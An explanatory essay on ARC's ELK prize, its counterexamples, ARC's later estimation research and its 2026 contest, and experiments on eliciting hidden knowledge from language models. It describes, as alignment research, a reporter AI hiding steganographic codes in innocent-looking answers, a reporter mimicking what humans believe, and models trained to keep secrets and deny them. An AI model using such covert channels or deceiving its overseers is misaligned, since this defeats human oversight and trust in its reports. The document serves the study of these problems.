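ARC lists sixteen people or teams who won prizes for proposing to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI. All the other winning ideas together had fewer winners.

The second AI is needed because simply rewarding reporters whose answers vary more doesn't ensure honesty. A developer might try this simpler approach because, when a theft with a hacked camera produces exactly the same video as a safe diamond, only the direct translator changes its answer. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state to randomly pick one of the many stories that fit the video. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind got only an honourable mention.

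The prize-winners tried to reward useful variation instead. In the most common version, the second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. True answers should help with this far more than random ones. *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022) builds the same incentive into the predictor by making the part that forecasts the video get its information about the world by questioning the reporter. A human simulator would pass on only what a person could have noticed, so the forecasts would be worse whenever a good one required more than human understanding.

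The breaker replies that the two models could settle on a code during training and use steganography, hiding messages in answers that look innocent. The reporter might answer "yes, it is there" to send one signal and "it is there, yes" to send another. It could also send signals through its answers to questions that people cannot answer, since nobody would mark those answers wrong. Twenty yes-or-no answers of this kind could encode any of more than a million messages (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

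A code can even carry more information than the truth. Suppose the diamond is safe in nine cases out of ten. The second AI could usually guess the honest answer, so hearing it conveys on average only

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

An arbitrary code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often conveys a full bit per answer, about twice as much, so training that rewards the reporter for being informative would favour the code. ARC thought that such simple hidden channels were essentially always available, so a proposal that one could break earned only an honourable mention.

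Better entries tried to close the channels by restricting the wording or range of possible answers and by checking that answers agreed with each other. The reporter then could not make up each answer separately. If it said that the thief left through the window, for example, it would also have to give a consistent answer about the glass. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalizing answers that were long, unpredictable or unlike human speech. They acknowledged that limiting length might make the predictor less competitive, and that penalizing unpredictable answers would stop simple codes but not hidden messages in general.

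ARC then needed a harder counterexample. The reporter could choose among complete, consistent accounts of the world that fit the video, and encode a message in its choice. For example, the vault's footage doesn't determine what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so the reporter could say anything about it. A developer can exclude questions that irrelevant. But when tampering is a real possibility, the footage also leaves much more relevant questions open, including the owner's most important one, whether any tampering took place. The reporter could then use its answer to that question as part of the message.

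ARC did not know whether a model could generally compute such a code. It could imagine cases in which this was feasible, but it considered their existence a substantive extra assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption. In this family, the difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 depended on whether ARC considered an assumption substantive.

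### Continuous answers

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, was the only prize-winner ARC listed for requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the world change its answers only slightly.

In a hypothetical example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each further attempt. An observer watching the video sees the screen move in the first nine attempts but not in the tenth, when it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator's descriptions of them are almost the same. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly, from the diamond being gone in the first nine attempts to it being safe in the tenth.

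A developer could try to penalise that jump. This requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the most direct one is the change in the predictor's activations. The developer would look for pairs of cases with similar activations and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart. The questions would be about things that normally change smoothly, such as an object's position.

The breaker answers that the predictor may not represent the world smoothly. It might store its beliefs as a list of sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the list but can mean that the diamond has left the building. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly between neighbouring states of the predictor. A human simulator could easily be smoother, in which case training would penalise the direct translator even though it is the honest reporter.

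The builder might respond by making the predictor learn a smoother representation, such as one in which the world develops continuously over time. Such a representation may not always exist, and even if it does, small causes can have abrupt effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC did not rule out that some other definition of continuity would favour the direct translator, but neither it nor the entrants had found one.

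This exchange seems to me the better advertisement for the game.

Marks identified a real difference between the two reporters, but the counterexample shows that the idea works only if large predictors represent the world smoothly. Anyone who could show that they do would have a reason to return to the idea.

Other winners proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter could read, compressing the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter, testing the reporter by altering that state, or training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors.

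### Who entered and what they learned

In the comments on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an ARC employee wrote that someone with, say, a degree in mathematics or computer science and no experience of alignment was probably a good fit for the field if they could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours. The estimate allowed ten hours for reading, ten for clearing up confusion and ten for the proposal. If every entry had taken that long, ARC would have bought nearly 6,000 hours of work at about $46 an hour. The real total is unknown, and experienced people could be much faster. One commenter with a long background in machine learning and alignment spent about five hours learning the report and one hour finding a proposal and a counterexample to it.

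A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had never done technical safety research, took a week off to try it. The manager found a strategy that handled the report's counterexamples to similar methods, but then saw that a very similar counterexample defeated it. The manager learned the most in the first three days, and did not think the result had brought anyone noticeably closer to solving alignment. A software engineer with 15 years' experience, but almost none in machine learning, could follow the opening part of the report easily and much of the rest with effort, and felt able to contribute to the problem for the first time. Another reader found the vocabulary of the counterexamples overwhelming and wished for a live class.

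Some entrants built on each other's work. David Dalrymple, one of the four people with a prize for an earlier idea, wrote in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that a remark by Scott Viteri had roughly doubled the chance of having the idea. Dalrymple calculated Viteri's share using the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds half the value when joining second and nothing when joining first, which averages to a quarter, so Dalrymple asked ARC to give Viteri 25% of the $5,000 prize. Viteri later won $10,000 for a full proposal.

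One participant who won nothing reported spending a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends, but still learning some basics of modern machine learning.

An entrant who had recently moved to Berkeley wrote a longer assessment afterwards. The entrant got most of the value from watching the builder and the breaker at work. ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among safety researchers in Berkeley in January and February 2022, and people held weekend retreats about it. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with the problem. One of them, a friend of the entrant, came to Berkeley to work on ELK, stayed in the field and later became a research resident at Anthropic.

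The same entrant saw many people struggle to understand how ELK fit into alignment. They asked whether it was the whole of alignment, what would remain if somebody solved it, and how anyone could have built the predictor safely in the first place. The contest may also have reduced independent thinking by getting so many newcomers to work on one question. These are reasonable complaints. The prize rewarded only skill at the game, which a person can learn without knowing how much the game matters.

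The contest may have helped ARC recruit. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 in the first round and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, is now ARC's executive director, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. But he had previously worked on AI at OpenAI and might have joined ARC without the contest.

### Scoring the entries

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. At a high level, though, most explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected. This suggests that the report explained the problem well, since outsiders reached many of ARC's ideas within weeks. It is weaker evidence that those are the only natural ideas, because the entrants had all read the same examples and ARC had told them which directions it found promising.

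Judging was harder than it had looked from the rules. ARC said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it did not plan to correct because its time was limited. It had consisted of only two researchers, Christiano and Xu, when the contest began, and it announced the results about three weeks after the deadline.

ARC had particular trouble judging the proposals to limit what the reporter could read. Its counterexample was a world in which a few parts of the predictor are enough to work out what a person will believe, but the truth depends on more parts. The ELK report had used a counterexample with the same structure against a slightly different penalty, so ARC could not say clearly whether this one was new and whether a proposal that required it deserved a prize. ARC avoided the question in most cases because the entries had other ingredients that required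 a more complicated counterexample.

Entrants had trouble predicting these decisions. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies within two hours, but found them suspiciously easy and hesitated to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time. At least one team that received an honourable mention later argued that ARC's counterexample for its category did not break its proposal.

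Outsiders could often see that a strategy failed, as the manager who took a week off did. The problem statement was much less clear about whether a counterexample was new, which the $5,000 prize depended on. An outsider could not have judged the $50,000 award even in principle, because one condition was that ARC had not already considered the idea, and only ARC knew what it had considered.

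## What did ARC turn the ELK problem into?

During the 2022 contest, ARC wanted a way to train an honest reporter. By November 2025 it had reorganised its research around a goal that doesn't involve a reporter. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes that goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The two goals are connected, and ARC refers readers to the ELK report for an explanation of its broader agenda. But ARC restated the problem several times in between, and each restatement made something more precise and gave something up.

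### Asking for reasons instead of answers

In ordinary training cases, the SmartVault's predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is on its pedestal and light from it reaches the camera. After undetectable tampering, it forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A developer who understood the usual reason could flag any forecast made for a different one and reject the plan, without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It avoids the hardest part of ELK, but the owner cannot learn from a flag where the diamond went, and a harmless novelty could also trigger one.

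The method needs an account of what counts as a "reason" for a model's behaviour. Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked for one in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They started from the way mathematicians often estimate a quantity, by assuming that things with no known connection are independent and then correcting the estimate when somebody points out a connection.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, show how this works. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of p and of p + 2 were independent, both would be prime about one time in 191. But p + 2 is odd whenever p is odd, which doubles the estimate to about one in 95. Taking division by 3 into account multiplies the estimate by three quarters, giving about one in 127. All such corrections together give about one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts. Together, these arguments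 improve the estimate without proving it.

The 2022 problem was to find a general procedure that takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of such arguments, and returns a reasonable estimate. For a neural network, the quantity might be its average loss and the arguments an explanation of why the loss is low. "Reason" was now defined fairly precisely as something that changes an estimate. But the problem no longer mentioned honesty or human concepts, and it was unclear what would count as solving it. Neyman and colleagues later wrote that ARC had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

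### The no-coincidence conjecture

Each correction to the twin-prime estimate explains why the previous guess was wrong. ARC believes that whenever a computation behaves in a way that would be wildly unlikely under a reasonable guess, some structure in the computation explains it, and someone could in principle point that structure out. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano notes that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle", and that most practising mathematicians and physicists hold some form of it.

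Eric Neyman turned the principle into a mathematical conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which ARC published in February 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, networks of logic gates that turn one string of bits into another of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. For a circuit C on strings of 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input) that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

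- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

When n = 3, the circuit has nine bits and 512 possible inputs, 64 of which end in three zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of those 64 has a one in eight chance of producing an output that ends in three zeros, so the expected number that do is about eight. The chance that none does is roughly (7/8)⁶⁴, or one in 5,000. With n = 5, it is (31/32)¹⁰²⁴, or about one in 130 trillion. In general, it is close to e^(−2ⁿ). The exact chances are a little lower because the outputs cannot repeat. If a random-looking circuit with n = 100 had the property, luck would not be a plausible explanation.

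Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips only the last bit of its input turns every input ending in zero into an output ending in one. The advice can include this reason, and V can check it quickly. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a similar reason that the advice can include, however intricate. The second condition rules out a V that accepts everything.

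V may accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice does not have to be a proof. The conjecture is very hard to refute. If every circuit with the property had a short proof of it, V could check the proof and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that some of these circuits have no short proof. That would imply P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. No person or AI system seems to have proved the conjecture either.

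The conjecture is true or false regardless of how many counterexamples ARC can think of, unlike the goal of the ELK prize. But it is about a circuit that shuffles bits, which has no outside world to know about. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that suitable advice exists, and a developer would still have to find it.

### Rare catastrophes and random samples

Low-probability estimation is closer to what a developer might do. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property when its inputs come from a precisely specified distribution, even if that probability is too small to find by random sampling. A funder later adopted it as a research problem.

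Neyman and colleagues explain how a solution would be useful. A developer builds a detector that flags a model's outputs if they look catastrophic, searches for the kinds of input most likely to lead to flagged outputs, and trains the model to produce them less often. This requires an estimate of how often the detector would flag an output. If it would do so for one in a billion inputs, a million test runs will almost certainly not produce a flagged output.

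Knowing the model's structure can make such a small probability much easier to estimate. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold together, and someone who has examined the model knows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million inputs, the chance of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

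Another weakness of the scheme is that a clever model might produce a catastrophic output that the detector labels harmless. The SmartVault's camera has the same problem. ARC hopes to deal with it through mechanistic anomaly detection, and Neyman and colleagues largely set it aside. Low-probability estimation therefore addresses how often the detector would flag an output as catastrophic, but not whether the detector can be trusted, which was the worry behind ELK.

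Sampling also provided the benchmark ARC had lacked. For any model whose outputs have variance σ², the average of k random runs has an expected squared error of σ²/k, and computing that average requires no understanding of the model. ARC's matching sampling principle is, roughly, that understanding the model can always do at least as well. Under this principle, every type of network has an estimator that can match the accuracy of k runs in about the time those runs would take, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the network. Such an explanation exists whatever the network's parameters are, and is no longer than roughly the parameters themselves.

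In the problem as stated so far, the explanation could simply contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues prevent this by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requiring the estimator to do well on average over contexts, since a short explanation cannot list the answer for every context.

They ask the estimator only to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. A circuit might ignore all but ten of its hundred input bits and, by chance, output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but the estimator still has to run the combinations to find the 49%. If it has time for only half of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling.

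The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, the ARC researcher Michael Winer explains it as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer's example is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose somebody checks 100 numbers and finds 60 scores of +1 and 40 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the scores average zero and are unrelated to each other, so the 100 checked scores don't change its estimate for the rest. The checked scores sum to 20, so its estimate of the overall average is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

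The distinction matters because a deceptive model might behave well on every input anyone tries. An estimator that generalises from those inputs would miss the deception, just as a person would.

ARC tried to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal test. The squared errors of sampling after one run, two runs, three runs and so on add up to σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, though very slowly. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. Researchers could then have searched for any estimator with a finite total and hoped that it would be mechanistic. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator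 queries the network, but the version about computing time is very likely false too.

The formal test would have been flawed even if the conjecture had been true, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often pass it without being mechanistic. ARC's confidence in the matching sampling principle itself fell only slightly, since the counterexample does not apply to it. But the principle still relies on the word "mechanistic", which remains undefined.

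### Estimating the output of a random network

ARC began with problems simpler than a neural network, such as estimating how often a random direction lies on the right side of several random planes at once. It then moved on to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that nobody has trained. An MLP passes a list of n numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights W and then replaces every negative number with zero, an operation written φ(z) = max(z, 0). With L hidden layers, the output is

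M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽²⁾ φ(W⁽¹⁾ x)) …).

In a random network, each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The solver receives the weights and must estimate

E[M(X)], where X ~ N(0, Iₙ),

which is the average output when the inputs are n independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

Finding the average output of a single unit in the first layer requires no test runs. If its weights are 3 and 4, the weighted sum of its inputs is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging 100 random runs instead would typically give an error of about 0.3. The second layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal or independent of one another. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries a limited set of summary statistics from layer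 to layer, starting with means, variances and correlations and adding more complicated ones for greater accuracy.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises a 2026 paper by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues. At a fixed depth, running a network of width n on k random inputs takes time proportional to n²k. The best new algorithm reaches an error of the same order in time proportional to nk, a factor of n faster. The guarantee applies when k grows at least as fast as n².

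The researchers also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as many operations for the same error. Using as much computation as N runs of the network, one algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, while sampling would usually find no cases. However, the new algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

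The method's guarantee holds for any fixed depth once the network is wide enough, but the compute it needs grows faster with depth than the compute sampling needs. Matching sampling remains an open problem when, for example, depth grows in proportion to width.

Trained networks are a much bigger gap. Cumulant propagation treats the numbers in each layer as roughly normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from that. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction. The base case is the network before training, and ARC has part of it. It still needs the inductive step, which would update the advice each time training changes the weights.

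Even tiny trained networks are difficult to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has failed to reach that level of understanding for one with 432, despite substantial effort.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC turned the random-network problem into a public contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants submit a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, and encouraged entrants to use AI. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

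The limit on computation is a number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, so faster hardware is no advantage. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give these terms:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
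| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | about 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes for the best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

One run through the Phase 1 network takes about 4.2 million operations, so the limit allows roughly 65,000 plain samples. The Phase 2 limit allows about the same number for a network eight times as large. The organisers compute reference answers using about 15,000 times as many samples as an entrant may use. According to AIcrowd, a program calculates each entry's mean squared error and improves the score of entries that use less computation than the limit. The final ranking depends on networks that no entrant has seen.

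Automatic scoring still needed supervision. One entrant disclosed that the counting software counted the multiplications in certain operations but not the additions, which roughly doubled the budget. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest written with AI help, reports this and says that two entries with implausibly good scores disappeared from the top of the public leaderboard after a rescore. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counting software.

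ARC's expectation about sampling did not hold in Phase 1, where the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd. By jamesrahenry's figures, plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ (lower is better). After the rescore, the public leader had 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ with a method that was still unpublished in August. The purely mechanistic methods in the published write-ups had stopped improving at around 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is worse than plain sampling.

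The depth of the network explains much of this. In jamesrahenry's tests, a basic mechanistic method and plain sampling performed about equally at a width of 256 units and a depth of 32 layers. At a width of 1,024 units, the mechanistic method stayed ahead to a depth of about 48 layers or more. AIcrowd made the Phase 2 network wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

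The change may have worked. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described an entry based on cumulant propagation that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard while using a quarter of the permitted computation. Submissions closed on 17 October. A participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that winners would be announced on 15 November, but as of early December the organisers do not seem to have published official results for either phase.

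### The two contests compared

| | ELK prize, 2022 | White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can score an entry? | ARC's researchers | A program for $120,000 of the main prizes, ARC's researchers for $30,000 |
| How far is the task from the original worry? | Close: entrants propose a way to train an honest reporter | Far: the networks have learned nothing, so they have no knowledge to report |
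| What would a win prove? | That the strategy survived the counterexamples ARC had already described, or gave it a promising idea | That the program estimated the average outputs of these networks more accurately for its cost than its rivals did |

Entrants in 2026 can calculate a score on their own computers before submitting anything. Even with a precise score, ARC and AIcrowd had to use judgement to choose the width and depth, and their Phase 1 choice favoured methods that would be little use against a model that misbehaves once in a billion inputs. Entrants who only wanted the lowest error had no reason to care about that limitation.

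The algorithmic prizes are meant to correct for this. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will award them at its discretion to the methods that most improve its understanding, preferring mechanistic ones. Entrants for these prizes again have to try to predict what ARC will find interesting, much as entrants did in 2022.

ARC says its earlier prizes were either more educational or less central to its research. The new contest is therefore closer to its researchers' daily work, but an outsider would find it much harder to see how the task relates to an AI system that hides things.

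### Why ARC prefers the newer goal, and what is missing

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into concrete experiments on current models. The matching sampling principle doesn't have this problem. Neyman and colleagues value it because they can check a method against sampling by experiment or proof, and because the quantity they estimate could be the probability of a catastrophe. Winer adds that the work is easy to divide. ARC can ask one academic to extend the method to transformers and another to try a problem from condensed matter physics, and neither has to settle what it means for a model to know something.

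Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, also likes that the agenda can fail visibly. He thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

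David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, had already written a series of posts on obstacles in the agenda, including one on low-probability estimation published on LessWrong in May 2025. In a more recent account, Winer acknowledges that ARC does not know how best to describe the structure that training creates and has not fully understood a single non-trivial example. ARC also can't rely on inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does, and a network's weights might be scrambled in the same way. ARC therefore plans to watch all of training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

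Handling real inputs is also difficult, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. Winer proposes learning about the world by sampling and about the model mechanistically, because the model, unlike the world, may have been shaped by training to fool people. ARC has spent little time on this, and even less on deciding what behaviour to train for.

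Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), the idea that originally connected this research to ELK, is in the worst state. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and most work on it has stopped while ARC studies why models get a low loss. Some of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but Winer writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". Until somebody can, the SmartVault's owners could at best use ARC's estimators to learn how often their detector would raise an alarm, and that estimate would not include thieves who fool the detector.

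## What happened when experimenters took up ELK?

ARC posed ELK for a hypothetical predictor, and one imagined counterexample was enough to defeat a proposal. An experiment needs a real model and known right answers to score the results against, but the answers that matter in ELK are the ones nobody can check. Experimenters have therefore kept some parts of the problem statement and used stand-ins for the rest. The original problem needs a model that knows the answer, a person who cannot check it, and a question clear enough that a wrong answer is plainly wrong.

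### Searching for truth without labels

A year after the ELK report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether, so that no labelling mistake could mislead them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A language model reads both versions. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training adjusts the probe to make this loss small on average:

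[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas if both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general lean towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real question. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still got 83.8% right with that model, so the model apparently had information that its answers no longer reflected. However, people could easily have answered the questions themselves, since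 many were about things like whether a film review was positive.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Any rule that sorts the questions into two groups, such as whether they contain the letter z, defines a function h that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. Every such rule therefore ties with the truth, just as the human simulator tied with the direct translator on training loss in the ELK report.

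The proof doesn't show which rule a probe will learn in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review. The accuracy of CCS and similar methods at judging the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the last word. In another, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included a randomly chosen opinion of hers. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review.

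A probe that reports what Alice thinks is a small-scale version of ELK's human simulator, and it appeared in a real model rather than in a breaker's hypothetical counterexample. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

### Hiding the answers from the method

Other experimenters gave a method correct labels for some cases and tested it on others whose labels they withheld. The task in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) most closely resembles the SmartVault problem. Models learn to predict measurements that stand in for some outcome, much as the vault's predictor predicts what a camera will show. A detection method may train only on cases where the measurements are accurate, and must then predict the outcome in cases where they are inaccurate.

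Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that this training does not give the models knowledge of the true outcome, so a method could fail simply because there was nothing to find. In their own design, training supplies the knowledge. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

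The main test trains a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applies it to Bob's hardest ones. Mallen and colleagues score it by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test did not involve difficulty, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

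The probes worked best in the middle layers of the network, where they usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt. In later layers they sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. When CCS was trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15% of the gap, compared with 54% when it was trained on Alice's easy questions alone.

Mallen and colleagues also ran a version of ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection. They fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95. But a quirky model has only two ways of answering, both built in by the researchers, so it is a much simpler case than a vault that could be tampered with in unknown ways.

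They explain that they didn't use questions that human experts can't answer because they couldn't have measured progress without correct answers. In their experiment, a developer plays the person who cannot check the answers by pretending not to have most of the answer key.

### Secrets, planted and unplanted

By 2025, researchers were also training models to conceal things. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it, another follows an encoded instruction without revealing its content, and the third writes as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks they could do well only by using those secrets. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each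 secret, which imitates a weak overseer supervising a stronger system.

The researchers compared methods that use only the model's input and output text with methods that read its activations. With the best text-only methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but these methods were less effective on the secret word. Reading activations usually helped too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active when somebody looks for it.

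A model that declines to answer doesn't have to use what it knows, unlike the predictor in ELK, which needs its knowledge of tampering to make its forecast.

Planting a secret can also make it artificially easy to find. In an earlier draft of the same study, methods that read activations looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the narrow training had left a bias in the activations. The researchers corrected for this by mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

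Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese language models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than planting secrets in models themselves. These models often refuse or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers started with 960 questions, kept those that one of the models answered least accurately, and tested the elicitation methods on 90 of them. For the answer key, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with another model.

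Further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the methods that helped most. The censored models could also judge whether their own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model could. No method removed all the falsehoods. The dishonesty is more realistic than a planted secret, but anyone with access to an uncensored encyclopaedia can check the answers. A model's occasional correct answers are also weaker evidence of knowledge than a planted fact, because they don't show that it knows every one of the 1,500 items on the list.

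### Three ways to upset an unsupervised method

The closest recent descendant of ELK is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which addresses tasks where human labels are poor. Its method trains a model on labels the model generates itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. The method matched training on correct labels in three tests, covering mathematical solutions, common misconceptions and the quality of a chatbot's replies. On tasks where models are far better than people, it did significantly better than training on human labels.

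Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that such tests were too convenient. Their set-up resembles the first round of builder and breaker. A method receives hard questions without labels and, in some versions, much easier questions with labels. The researchers use the correct answers to the hard questions only for scoring. They compared prompting methods against several kinds of probe, including CCS and a probe trained only on the easy questions, and made the task harder in three ways.

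The methods often picked up something more conspicuous than truth. The researchers used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed the result by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers also asked for the factual accuracy of a set of political statements, but the labels from nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched accuracy.

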